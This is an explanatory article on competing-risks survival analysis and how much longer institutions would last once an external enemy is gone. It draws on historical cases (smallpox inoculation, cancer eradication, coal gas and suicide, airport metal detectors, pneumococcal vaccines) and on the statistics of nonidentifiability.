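# Competing risks and the durability of institutions that no longer face rivals

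## What does it mean to be at risk from several causes at once?

Competing risks are possible causes of an ending, where the first to occur prevents us from observing when the others would have caused it. If a cancer patient dies of a stroke, nobody can learn when the cancer would have killed him. Actuaries and epidemiologists developed the theory for cases like this, but it applies to anything that can end in more than one way, including firms, governments and states.

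Suppose a state faces two dangers. A neighbour may conquer it, or it may break down from within through revolt, civil war, a takeover by insiders or decay. If conquest becomes impossible, perhaps because the neighbour has collapsed, how much safer the state becomes depends on what happens to the internal danger. Cutting the risk by the share of states that have ended in conquest works only if the internal danger stays the same, and it may not. A foreign enemy might hold quarrelling factions together, so that they turn on each other once it has gone. It might equally drain the treasury and provoke the revolts that bring the government down, in which case its disappearance reduces both dangers. Testing these possibilities requires exact terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last.

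### Hazard and survival

The hazard is the chance that a state ends in the next short interval, usually a year, given that it has survived until now. Rodríguez (2001) defines it formally in *Competing Risks*, a set of lecture notes, as the probability that the ending falls between time *t* and time *t* + d*t*, given survival to *t*, divided by d*t* as d*t* shrinks towards zero. The hazard at age 300 therefore concerns only states that reached 300.

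A cause-specific hazard is the part of the hazard due to one cause. In Rodríguez's example, a woman may stop using an intrauterine device because she becomes pregnant, her body expels it, or she has it removed for medical or personal reasons. Each of these four causes has its own hazard. For a state, the external hazard is the yearly chance that rivals end it, chiefly by conquest or forced absorption. The internal hazard covers everything that ends it from within.

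Each ending has exactly one cause, so an institution's chance of ending this year is its chance of ending by conquest plus its chance of ending by internal failure. When causes strike together, as when a neighbour annexes a country during a civil war, Rodríguez treats the combination as a further cause with its own hazard. This preserves the sum but blurs the line between external and internal causes. The sum also holds whether or not the causes influence each other, although nearly everything else in the subject depends on whether they do.

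The chance of surviving until time *t* is exp(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard accumulated up to then. If the hazard has the same value *h* every year, *H* is *ht* and the chance of survival is exp(−*ht*), as Rodríguez derives in a separate set of slides. The mean life is the area under that curve, which is 1/*h*, as Rocke (2024) gives for the constant-hazard case in *Basic Quantities and Models*.

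As an illustration, using round numbers that are not estimates, a state might face an external hazard of 0.25% a year and an internal hazard of 0.25% a year. The total hazard is 0.5% a year, so the mean life is 1/0.005 = 200 years. The chance of lasting a century is exp(−0.5), about 61%, and the chance of lasting five centuries is about 8%. Half of a large group of such states would be gone after about 139 years, well before the mean, because a few very long-lived states raise the mean. Conquest, the external hazard, would account for half of all the endings.

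A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. It implies that a 400-year-old state can expect to last another 200 years, the same as a new one. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a survival analysis of premodern societies, finds that the risk of termination rises over roughly the first 200 years and then levels off, so that some states persist for millennia. When the hazard changes with age, the formula with accumulated hazard still holds, but 1/*h* no longer gives the mean lifetime.

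### What counts as the death of an institution

All of this assumes that we can tell when an institution has ended. There is little dispute about when a person has died, but at least three definitions of when a state has ended are in use, and they produce very different hazards.

The narrowest definition is loss of sovereignty. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who began the systematic study of state death, also considers whether a state drops out of the international system. Linda Kinstler (2026), in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות*, reports Fazal's count that 66 of 207 states had died by 2000, most of them violently. Fazal also observes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The two figures are consistent only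 if the 207 include states formed after 1816, so even under one definition, the share of states that died depends on which states are counted.

Coding decisions also affect the measured death rate of states. In a data set that Kinstler describes, the Dominican Republic has two entries, one before and one after the American occupation of 1916 to 1924, but the occupation of 1965 to 1966 does not appear. The countries that Germany overran in the Second World War also drop out of the system and later return. A death rate calculated from such a list therefore includes many states that came back.

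Under a second definition, a state dies when its central authority collapses. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, holds that a state exists wherever a set of state-like political entities controls a populated territory, with or without foreign recognition. He counts both Somalia in 1991 and Iraq in 2003 as state deaths. A count based on lost sovereignty would omit Somalia, because no foreign power took over its diplomacy in 1991. Lemke's wider definition greatly increases the number of deaths. It also changes their apparent causes, since he finds that neither a state's strength nor its victories in war are associated with longer survival.

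The third definition counts the replacement of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules essential for selecting leaders, and on that basis lists more than 2,000 regimes in 197 polities between 1789 and 2016, or about ten per polity. In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the compilers of the data count 43 regime changes in Bolivia since its independence in 1825, or one every four and a half years, whereas the Sultanate of Oman has lasted for centuries. If the hazard is assumed constant, Bolivia's rate is about 22% a year. Yet Bolivia has been a sovereign state the whole time, so under the first definition it has never died.

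The choice of definition also decides which causes appear at all. According to Knutsen and colleagues, regimes most often break down through coups and through transformations steered by incumbents. A coup leaves sovereignty intact, so a list of states that lost sovereignty will miss most internal failures and make conquest look like the main danger. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that conquest and occupation virtually cease after 1945, which is informative about the external hazard but reveals very little about the internal one. A comparison of a state's risk before and after it loses an enemy has to use the same definition for both periods, preferably one that counts internal failures.

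The question is sharpest for an institution with no rivals anywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The term covers more than world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists as possible forms a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it, and even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

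Bostrom's singleton has two powers. It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, and it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. By definition, an agency able and willing to stop every internal threat has an internal hazard of about zero, but that doesn't show whether a real authority could acquire such a power. A looser sense of "singleton" is therefore more useful for studying durability, meaning a single agency at the top that no rival can threaten, whose internal hazard is still to be found out. Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to prevent internal challenges from emerging.

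He also gives a reason to worry about the absence of rivals. If one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and more flourishing societies may serve as a model for reform. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton. The argument is about how bad things could get, and only partly about how long they would last. It bears on duration because some of the mechanisms he lists, including invasion and revolution, can end a bad regime, so a bad singleton might be both miserable and durable.

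### When one cause disappears

To keep track of what happens after a cause has gone, one more quantity helps. The substitution coefficient, *s*, is this reference's own bookkeeping device and not a standard measure in epidemiology or political science. It comes from a single equation:

internal hazard afterwards = internal hazard before + *s* × external hazard removed

*s* is the rise in the internal hazard divided by the external hazard removed, so the total hazard falls by (1 − *s*) times the amount removed.

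If *s* is 0, the internal danger stays the same and the state keeps the whole benefit. In the example, the state's risk of ending falls from 0.5% to 0.25% a year, and its mean life doubles to 400 years. (People gain far less from the removal of a large cause of death because their other hazards climb steeply with age, a result demographers call the Taeuber paradox.) If *s* is between 0 and 1, new internal danger cancels part of the gain. If *s* is 1, it cancels all of the gain, and the state is exactly as fragile as before. If *s* is above 1, the state would have been safer with its enemy, because the enemy was suppressing more danger than it posed. If *s* is below 0, the internal hazard falls too, as it would if the wars had been causing the revolts.

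| *s* | Internal hazard afterwards, per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.125% | 800 years | 88% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 years | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.375% | 267 years | 69% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.625% | 160 years | 54% |

The mean life does not change linearly with *s*. Substitution of one half removes two-thirds of the 200 years the state would otherwise have gained. When *s* is negative, the mean life rises faster and faster as *s* falls, until at −1 the internal hazard in this example reaches zero and the state lasts forever. Small errors in a negative *s* can therefore produce absurd lifespans.

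A rise in the number of internal collapses does not by itself show that *s* is above 0. In the example, the chance that the state collapses from within during its first century is about 20% while the enemy is there and about 22% once it has gone, even with *s* at exactly 0, because more states survive long enough to collapse. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point with an imaginary drug trial. Patients can die of the disease under study, at a hazard of 1, or of something else, at a hazard of 0.5. A treatment halves the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged. The share of patients who eventually die of other causes still rises from a third to a half, because the treatment keeps more of them alive long enough to do so. The coefficient *s* concerns the hazard among survivors, and in this trial their hazard of dying from other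 causes did not change.

The value of *s* also depends on how the danger went away, so it is not a fixed property of a state. Koller and colleagues relay an example about a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had eliminated them, other causes of death would operate as before, and *s* would be 0. If people had given up smoking, deaths from heart disease and chronic lung disease would fall too, and *s* would be below 0. By analogy, a state that loses its enemy through a peace treaty may disarm, while one that has conquered its enemy has a large army and a resentful new province to govern, so there is no reason to expect the same *s* for both. A historical list of when and how states ended is not enough on its own to determine *s*, because it includes only the first cause to strike each state.

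### Bernoulli's smallpox calculation

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli was the first to work out the effect of removing a cause of death. He studied smallpox to show what France would gain from inoculation, which then meant deliberately giving a healthy person a mild case. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, found that others read the work to the Royal Academy of Sciences for him in March and April 1760 while he stayed in Basel, though some accounts have him presenting it in Paris. It was not published until 1766. Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, contains an English text with an introduction by the biomathematician Sally Blower.

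Bernoulli started from a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up for Breslau, and used it to trace 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reached the age of one. He lacked data on smallpox by age, so he assumed that each year the disease attacks one in eight of those who have not yet had it and kills one in eight of those it attacks. This let him divide each year's deaths into those from smallpox and those from all other causes. In the first year of life, smallpox killed about 17 of the 1,300 and other causes killed 283. Daw (1979), in *Smallpox and the double decrement table*, credits him with the first table of this kind, which actuaries call a double decrement table.

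Bernoulli then removed smallpox from the table. Without it, 1,017 children would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. In the original table 133 of the 1,000 die of other diseases during the second year, so he let 135.3 of the 1,017 die of them, and did the same for each later year. By the age of 25 he had about 644 survivors where the original table had 565. Average life at birth rose from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months, a gain of about 2/17. By his own estimate smallpox killed only a thirteenth or fourteenth of each generation, but the gain was large because most of those it killed were children.

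The whole result depends on the step from 133 to 135.3, which assumes that the extra survivors die of other diseases at the old rate. Bernoulli thought this proportion "undoubtedly" right. In the notation above, he set *s* to 0. Dietz and Heesterbeek call this independence of the two risks the key assumption of his model, and mention recent evidence that it needs modification. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the memoir before the Academy in November 1760 and published a more general method the following year. His method works for any cause of death and needs only the deaths from that cause at each age and the number of people still alive, but it also assumes that the two death rates act independently.

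## If one cause of death is removed, how much longer is life?

If the other death rates stay the same, as Bernoulli assumed, the gain in length of life depends on how much of the total hazard the removed cause accounted for and how fast the remaining hazard rises with age. Removing a cause behind 18% of deaths can lengthen the average life by about 3% or by more than a fifth, depending on how fast that hazard rises.

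### A hazard that never changes

With a constant hazard *h*, the mean life is 1/*h*. Removing a cause that supplies a share *p* of the hazard leaves a hazard of (1 − *p*)*h*, so the mean life is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*). Removing a tenth of the hazard lengthens the mean life by 11%, removing half doubles it, and removing nine-tenths makes it ten times as long.

The factor climbs steeply as *p* approaches 1, so a small disagreement about the past can lead to very different predictions. If one historian blames conquest for 90% of state deaths and another blames it for 95%, the end of conquest would make states last ten times as long by the first estimate and twenty times as long by the second.

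With substitution, the factor becomes 1/(1 − *p*(1 − *s*)).

| Share of the hazard removed (*p*) | Mean life multiplied by, if *s* = 0 | If *s* = 0.1 | If *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

A little substitution removes more than half of the gain when the lost cause supplied nearly all of the risk. For a state that owed 90% of its risk to invaders, an *s* of 0.1 cuts the factor from 10 to 5.3, but the same *s* barely changes the factor when the lost cause supplied 18%. An error in *s* therefore matters most for the states that seem to gain the most from losing their enemies.

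The gain from removing two causes also isn't the sum of the gains from removing each one. If each supplies 40% of the hazard, removing either multiplies mean life by 1.67, while removing both multiplies it by 5. The share of the total gain credited to each cause therefore depends on which is removed first.

The formula assumes that a death at any age takes away the same amount of life, which is not true of smallpox. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *The geography of smallpox in England before vaccination*, put smallpox at 8.3% of all deaths in Sweden between 1774 and 1795, and at 10 to 20% of burials in London, Manchester and several other northern towns. By the formula, eliminating smallpox would have added about 9% to the average life in Sweden and 11 to 25% in the towns. But 95% of the Swedes who died of it around 1790 were under ten, and a child who escapes it has more years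 to gain than the average victim of other diseases. With Bernoulli's own estimate of smallpox's share of deaths, the formula gives a gain of about 8%, whereas his table gave 12%.

### Cancer and the Taeuber paradox

For a disease of old age, the formula's error is in the opposite direction and much larger. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz worked out the American case in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977), which begins with two arguments that both sound right. The first is that a cure for cancer would prevent about 350,000 deaths in the following year and lower the national death rate by nearly 18%. The second is that everybody dies of something, so there would eventually be as many deaths as before, with heart disease in place of cancer. Keyfitz called this conflict the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had pointed it out.

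Both arguments leave out the time that passes before a patient saved from one cause of death dies of another. Keyfitz put the death rate at the relevant ages at about 0.0008 a month, so of 30,000 people saved from cancer in a given month, about 24 would die of other causes before the month ended. Over the following decades, however, the survivors reach ages at which heart disease and other conditions are common. The usual calculation removes cancer from the life table and leaves every other death rate at each age unchanged. By that calculation, American men at 1964 rates would have gained 2.265 years, or 3% of their life expectancy.

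Under a constant hazard, removing the same 18% of deaths would have added 22%, or about 15 years, to a male life expectancy that was then about 67. This is because a man saved from cancer could expect to live about 82 more years whatever his age. Real cancer patients are mostly old, so they gain much less. Dividing the 2.265 years by the roughly 18% of people saved gives each of them only twelve or thirteen more years on average.

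Keyfitz wanted a measure for smaller improvements too, since medicine is more likely to prevent 1% of cancer deaths than all of them. He called it *H*, a different quantity from the accumulated hazard that shares the letter. Let *l*(*a*) be the share of newborns who survive to age *a*. Then

*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*

The denominator is life expectancy at birth. The formula comes from cutting death rates at every age by a small fraction δ. Since the chance of survival is an exponential of the accumulated hazard, this cut turns *l*(*a*) into *l*(*a*) raised to the power 1 − δ, which is close to *l*(*a*) − δ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*). Summing over all ages shows that life expectancy grows by the fraction δ*H*. *H* is therefore the percentage gain in life expectancy from a 1% cut in death rates at every age.

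If the hazard is constant, *H* is 1, and cutting the hazard by 1% adds 1% to life expectancy. If the number of survivors falls along a straight line with age, as in John Graunt's seventeenth-century life table, *H* is one half. If everybody died at exactly 75, *H* would be 0, because a slightly lower death rate would not lengthen anyone's life. The more deaths are concentrated in old age, the less a given cut in the death rate lengthens life.

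Since cause-specific hazards add up to the total hazard, *H* also splits into parts for each cause that add up exactly, which the older method of deleting causes one at a time could not offer. Keyfitz calculated the parts for the United States:

| Cause of death | Men 1930 | Men 1964 | Women 1930 | Women 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory tuberculosis | 0.0194 | 0.0012 | 0.0190 | 0.0005 |
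| Other infectious and parasitic disease | 0.0253 | 0.0018 | 0.0211 | 0.0015 |
| Cancer | 0.0186 | 0.0302 | 0.0289 | 0.0308 |
| Heart, circulatory and kidney disease | 0.0636 | 0.0840 | 0.0622 | 0.0650 |
| All causes, including those not listed | 0.3272 | 0.2073 | 0.2932 | 0.1571 |

In 1930 a 1% fall in all death rates added about a third of a percent to a man's life expectancy, but by 1964 it added only a fifth of a percent. Keyfitz explained that earlier medicine had mostly dealt with infections, and people saved from them lived a long time before dying of something else. The remaining causes were concentrated late in life, so each further success added less to life expectancy. His figure for cancer in men, 0.0302, means that preventing 1% of cancer deaths would add 0.03% to life expectancy. If the risk of death were the same at every age, preventing 1% of deaths from a cause responsible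 for 18% of all deaths would add six times as much.

The gain also depends on age. For an American man aged 60, a 1% cut in cancer deaths added 0.12% to his remaining life expectancy, about four times the percentage at birth. If institutions age, an old one would likewise gain proportionally more than a new one from the removal of a danger that strikes late.

The same share of past endings could therefore support very different forecasts for institutions, depending on whether the other dangers increase with age. If they do, the factor 1/(1 − *p*) overstates the benefit of removing a danger that strikes late. Whether states become more likely to end as they get older is a separate empirical question.

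Keyfitz regarded even his 3% as an upper limit because the calculation assumes that causes of death are independent. He thought they were usually positively related, so that people who get cancer are also more susceptible to heart disease and other illnesses than others of their age. Those saved by a cure would therefore be unusually frail and die sooner than the life table implies. If the rescued men lived for six more years instead of twelve or thirteen, the gain would be about half as large.

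He went further and suggested that the listed causes might be "mere variants of the same underlying disease entity". If heart disease and cancer are two ways in which ageing cells fail, curing one will lengthen life only a little, and medicine should target ageing itself. Similarly, if weak finances expose a government to both conquest and revolt, removing its foreign enemies may not help it last much longer.

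The ceiling holds only when the dependence runs in that direction. If the removed cause was making the others worse, *s* is below 0 and the gain can be larger than it would be under independence. Keyfitz expected positive dependence among diseases in general but did not measure it. To learn how the other causes respond, someone has to remove one and observe the result.

### Smallpox and measles in Glasgow

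The first large removal of this kind came with vaccination against smallpox after 1800. In his essay on population, the economist Thomas Malthus treated smallpox as one of the ways mortality kept the population down to what the food supply could support. He predicted that if vaccination eliminated deaths from smallpox, deaths from other causes would rise. On this view *s* is 1 almost by construction, because as long as people have as many children as before, the food supply determines the total number of deaths, whichever diseases cause them.

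Robert Watt, a Glasgow physician, seemed to have found the evidence. While preparing his *Treatise on the history, nature, and treatment of chincough* (whooping cough), he went through thirty years of the city's death registers, expecting to measure how many children vaccination had saved. He published the results with the treatise in 1813 as *An inquiry into the relative mortality of the principal diseases of children*. Smallpox fell from 19.6% of all deaths in the city between 1783 and 1788 to 3.9% between 1807 and 1812. Over the same years, measles rose from 0.9% of deaths to 10.8%, and the share of deaths among children under ten rose slightly, from 53.5% to 55.7%.

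Watt accepted that vaccination prevented smallpox, and he offered two explanations for the rise in measles deaths. The first was that some weak children whom smallpox would have killed now lived long enough to die of measles. Keyfitz made the same argument about frailty a century and a half later. Watt also came to believe that smallpox had made later measles milder in those who survived it, so children who had never had smallpox got more severe measles. The first effect would raise the measles death rate without making any individual child more vulnerable, whereas the second would endanger healthy children too.

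Watt's counts give only an unreliable estimate of *s*. Between the decades 1783–1792 and 1803–1812, smallpox deaths fell from 3,466 to 1,013. If nearly all of these were children under ten, as in Sweden, young children's deaths from other causes rose from about 6,450 to 9,900. Dividing the rise by the fall gives an *s* of 1.4, which would mean that vaccination had made things worse. But Glasgow was growing quickly, and more children means more deaths at the same death rate. If the number of children had grown by a third, *s* would be about 0.36, and if it had grown by half, about 0.05. The case for full substitution therefore depends almost entirely on a population figure that Watt left out of his calculation.

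There are other reasons for doubt. One epidemic, in 1808, accounted for 787 of the 1,655 measles deaths in the later decade. Migrants from the Highlands and Ireland were crowding into bad housing, which would have spread measles whether or not anyone vaccinated. One contemporary, Edward Rigby, objected in *On the Improbability of Measles Being Influenced by Vaccination* (1814), using evidence from Norwich, where hardly any poor children were vaccinated before 1812. Smallpox killed more than two hundred people there in 1808 and 1809, and measles followed in 1810. If smallpox made measles mild, this epidemic should have been mild, because a large proportion of the children who caught measles had probably just had smallpox, but it was deadlier than any the city had known for many years.

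Rigby also saw that vaccination would increase measles deaths even if measles stayed just as dangerous. He reasoned that if Norwich had vaccinated before 1808, two hundred more children would have been alive in 1810 to catch measles, and some of them would have died. The imaginary drug trial worked the same way.

In the 1860s the statistician William Farr still accepted Watt's idea that Glasgow's children had gone on dying in nearly the same numbers after smallpox vaccination. He compared the city to a neglected garden, where keeping off thistledown only leaves the ground to other weeds. Later demographic work is more favourable to vaccination. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, found that survival in British towns improved enormously between about 1750 and the early nineteenth century, and that inoculation, isolation and then vaccination against smallpox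 contributed significantly. By 1850 infants in Liverpool and Manchester, among the country's worst cities, died at rates no higher than those in small market towns a century earlier.

Death rates among children aged one to four rose again from about 1830 to 1870. Davenport links the rise to scarlet fever, which became much more lethal in the 1830s. The same pattern appeared in Scandinavia and the United States, in villages as well as cities, and faded after 1870 as the disease grew milder. A change in the bacterium explains this timing better than a delayed effect of vaccination, in which other diseases replaced smallpox as Malthus predicted. Records for large towns are thin for these decades, so nobody can estimate *s* precisely. The improvement in urban survival makes full substitution very unlikely, and for deaths as a whole *s* was probably much nearer to 0 than to 1. An effect on measles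 alone remains possible.

### Coal gas and suicide

The gas that British households used for cooking and heating once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it was a common means of suicide. During the 1960s suppliers changed how they made the gas, and its carbon monoxide content fell. The change is a useful test because it removed one cause of death for reasons that had nothing to do with preventing suicide or with how many people wanted to die.

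Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, compared suicide rates between 1960 and 1971 by age, sex and method, in England and Wales and separately in Scotland. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group as the carbon monoxide in domestic gas fell. He checked other explanations for the drop, including a new edition of the international rules for classifying deaths and the possibility that some suicides were being recorded as accidents. He concluded that the fall in carbon monoxide was the likely cause, and that neither better psychiatric care nor voluntary organisations could account for the pattern.

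Suicides by other methods generally rose over the same period, markedly in some groups. Kreitman called the opposite movements in certain groups "compensatory". Other causes seemed at first to be replacing the one removed, much as Watt thought measles had done.

The national suicide rate still fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience and the trend in other developed countries, as Kreitman and Platt (1984) point out in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*. The raw *s* is therefore somewhere between 0 and 1, because other methods offset part of the gain but not all of it. The change in gas may also explain less of the rise in other methods than it seems to. Suicide by other methods closely followed unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980, so some of the rise would probably have happened even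 if the old gas had stayed in use. A correlation between two series that both drift upwards is weak evidence of cause, and Kreitman and Platt describe the link as complex and probably indirect. But the correlation was still 0.70 between 1964 and 1974, and later research on the years up to 1975 found that few of the people who could no longer use gas had turned to another method. The best reading is an *s* closer to 0 than to 1.

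Household gas also became less poisonous in the United States, but the results there were less uniform. During the 1950s, suicides by car exhaust increased as more people owned cars. This shift from gas to exhaust occurred among men but not women. A single *s* for a whole population can therefore be an average of groups that behave differently, and it depends on whether a close substitute is spreading at the time.

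### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

People planning an attack have more reason than people in a crisis to look for another method. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used the change to study how terrorists respond when one kind of attack becomes harder.

In earlier work, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) treated terrorists as people who choose among methods, and predicted that making one method harder would push them towards others. They found that metal detectors cut hijackings while other forms of hostage-taking increased, and that international agreements had no discernible effect. In a companion study, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) looked at four policies introduced between 1973 and 1986, including extra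 protection for American embassies and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and judged metal detectors the most successful.

Studying one type of attack at a time can miss shifts from one type to another. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore modelled the types together, using quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the past values of all of them, so a fall in hijackings can show up later as a rise in kidnappings. They added terms that switch on when a policy begins. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages.

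The drop in attacks on diplomats lowers *s*, and the rise in the other three raises it. The net effect depends on the sizes of the changes and on the unit of counting. If eight kidnappings replace ten hijackings, *s* is 0.8 in incidents but close to 0 in people held, because an aircraft carries many more hostages than a kidnapper takes. If deaths are counted instead, assassinations can make *s* higher than it is in incidents. Sandler made a related point in an account published by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), saying that when attackers turned from protected buildings to people, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. These results establish that *s* was above 0 for the close alternatives to hijacking, but they don't support any particular number for terrorism as a whole.

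The evidence is also weaker than its frequent citation suggests. A summary of a systematic review from Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings, but says only that attackers may switch to other kinds of attack.

For institutions, this reasoning applies to dangers that come from the same people. A faction that had hoped to take power with the help of a foreign army must find another way once there are no foreign armies, and may well do so. There is no reason to expect a danger that nobody plans, such as a failed harvest, to shift in this way.

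### Pneumococcal strains outside the vaccine

The pneumococcus is a bacterium that lives harmlessly in the nose and throat of many children but sometimes invades the lungs, blood or brain. It has about a hundred types, which differ in their outer coating. Conjugate vaccines link pieces of the coating to a protein so that infants respond to them. Each vaccine protects against only some of the types. American children began to receive the first one in wide use in 2000, and it covered seven.

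Vaccinated children stopped carrying those seven types and stopped falling ill from them. Types outside the vaccine then filled the space left in the nose and throat, a process researchers call serotype replacement. Of the cases here, it has the clearest mechanism, because the types compete for the same space and the vaccine removes some of them.

Carriage and disease give different values of *s*. Suppose that for every vaccine-type carrier who disappears, *r* carriers of other types appear, and that each new carrier is *k* times as likely to develop serious disease. Each unit of disease removed is then replaced by *r* × *k* units, so *s* for disease is *r* × *k*. If other types fully replace the vaccine types, *r* is 1. If they are also half as likely to invade the body, *s* for disease is 0.5, even though the number of children who carry the bacterium has not changed.

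This is broadly what happened. Replacement in carriage was nearly complete, so *s* there was near 1. Serious disease in young children fell substantially because the replacement types were generally less invasive, and *s* for disease in that group was well below 1. Older adults had benefited indirectly from the vaccine because children no longer passed the original types on to them, but they lost more of this gain to replacement in some countries than in others.

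Manufacturers responded by adding more types to the vaccine. The thirteen-type version released in 2010 included 19A, which had spread after 2000, and later versions cover still more types. Each new version targets some of the replacing types and leaves the space to those it doesn't cover. The rise also took several years, so a study that ended soon after the first vaccine arrived would have underestimated *s* for disease.

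## Can past records show what would happen without an external enemy?

Records of when and how states ended are not enough to show how long those states would have lasted without enemies. Researchers could estimate substitution after the change in British household gas because they had figures from before and after it. But for most of history, states lived with the threat of conquest, and once a rival had conquered one, nobody could find out when it would otherwise have collapsed. Historians can make an assumption about the conquered states, but assumptions that lead to very different forecasts fit the same records equally well.

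### Two histories with the same records

Suppose a historian has a complete list of thousands of states like the one in the earlier example, each facing an external and an internal hazard of 0.25% a year, with the date and cause of every ending. The states last 200 years on average, and at every age half of the endings are conquests and half are collapses from within.

Asking what would have happened without conquest means assigning each state two dates, which statisticians call latent failure times. One is the date rivals would conquer it if it had not already collapsed, and the other is the date it would collapse if rivals had not already conquered it. Only the earlier of the two events happens.

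Suppose the two dates are independent. A state that falls to an invader in year 120 would then have had the same prospects as any other state that reached year 120. If conquest becomes impossible, the internal hazard stays at 0.25% and the mean life doubles to 400 years.

Now suppose instead that invaders succeed only against states that would have collapsed within a few months anyway. Without conquest, these states end at almost the same dates from a different cause, and the mean life stays near 200 years. The value of *s* is 0 in the first history and 1 in the second.

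Both histories produce the same list. A longer list would not help, because the historian already knows the hazard from each cause at every age. The list records only each state's first ending, so it cannot show what would have happened later to the conquered states.

Records of when states ended, and from which cause, cannot show whether the causes were independent. The statistician David Cox pointed out this problem for two causes in the 1950s, and Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved it for any number. He assumed that the researcher knows the records perfectly, with no sampling error, and showed that some set of independent causes will always reproduce them. For example, the share of surviving states that rivals conquer at each age can be treated as the hazard in a world where conquest is the only danger, and the same can be done for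 internal collapse. If a new set of states then faced both dangers independently, it would produce the original records, even if the real causes were tightly linked.

A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data, and Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat a good fit as confirmation of that assumption. He gave the example of an imaginary species exposed to two causes of death, whose members were more vulnerable to one cause if they could resist the other for a long time. In one version, 37% of them would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units) if only the first cause existed. The usual calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, puts that figure at 14%.

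This error makes the animals seem more fragile than they are, whereas Keyfitz expected the assumption of independence to make cancer patients seem sturdier than they are. Either could happen with states. Weaknesses such as poor finances, which can expose a state to both conquest and collapse, would make states seem sturdier than they are. But size might protect an empire from invaders and also make it harder to govern. In that case, the states that escape conquest would be the most likely to collapse, and states would seem more fragile than they are.

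Later work made the problem look worse. According to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), Martin Crowder described an "identifiability crisis" in 1991. He had shown that even someone who knew how long units would last under each cause alone could not tell from the records how the two causes were related. That matters less here, since forecasting how long a state would last without enemies requires only its survival under internal causes. According to *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022), two models that both assume dependence, but to different degrees, can also produce the same records, so the choice is not limited to independence and one alternative.

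### What the records rule out

Past records can set limits on the answer. In the example, 36.8% of the states are still standing in year 200, 31.6% have collapsed from within and rivals have conquered the other 31.6%. The historian wants to know what share would have survived to year 200 if states could fall only from internal causes. That share includes the states still standing and excludes the collapsed ones, so it depends on how many of the conquered states would have collapsed by then. The share is 36.8% if all of them would have and 68.4% if none would have. The biostatistician Arthur Peterson published these limits in 1976. If the risks of collapse and conquest are independent, the share is 60.7%.

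| Year | Lowest share surviving internal causes | Share under independence | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
| 200 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.684 |
| 500 | 0.082 | 0.287 | 0.541 |

The gap between the limits always equals the share of states that rivals have conquered by then. The records are therefore least informative where conquest was most common, which is also where ending it seems likely to increase survival the most. Until about year 440 in this example, the independent figure is nearer the top of the range, so it could overestimate survival by more than it could underestimate it. After that, it is nearer the bottom.

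*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, describes Peterson's limits as sharp at any single date, so nobody can narrow them without a further assumption. But not every path between the limits is possible. In the example, 12% of all states collapse from within between years 100 and 200. Those collapses would have happened without conquest too, so the share that would survive without conquest must fall by at least 12 points over that century. A path from 0.65 to 0.60 stays inside the limits at both dates, but it falls by only 5 points, so it is inconsistent with the records.

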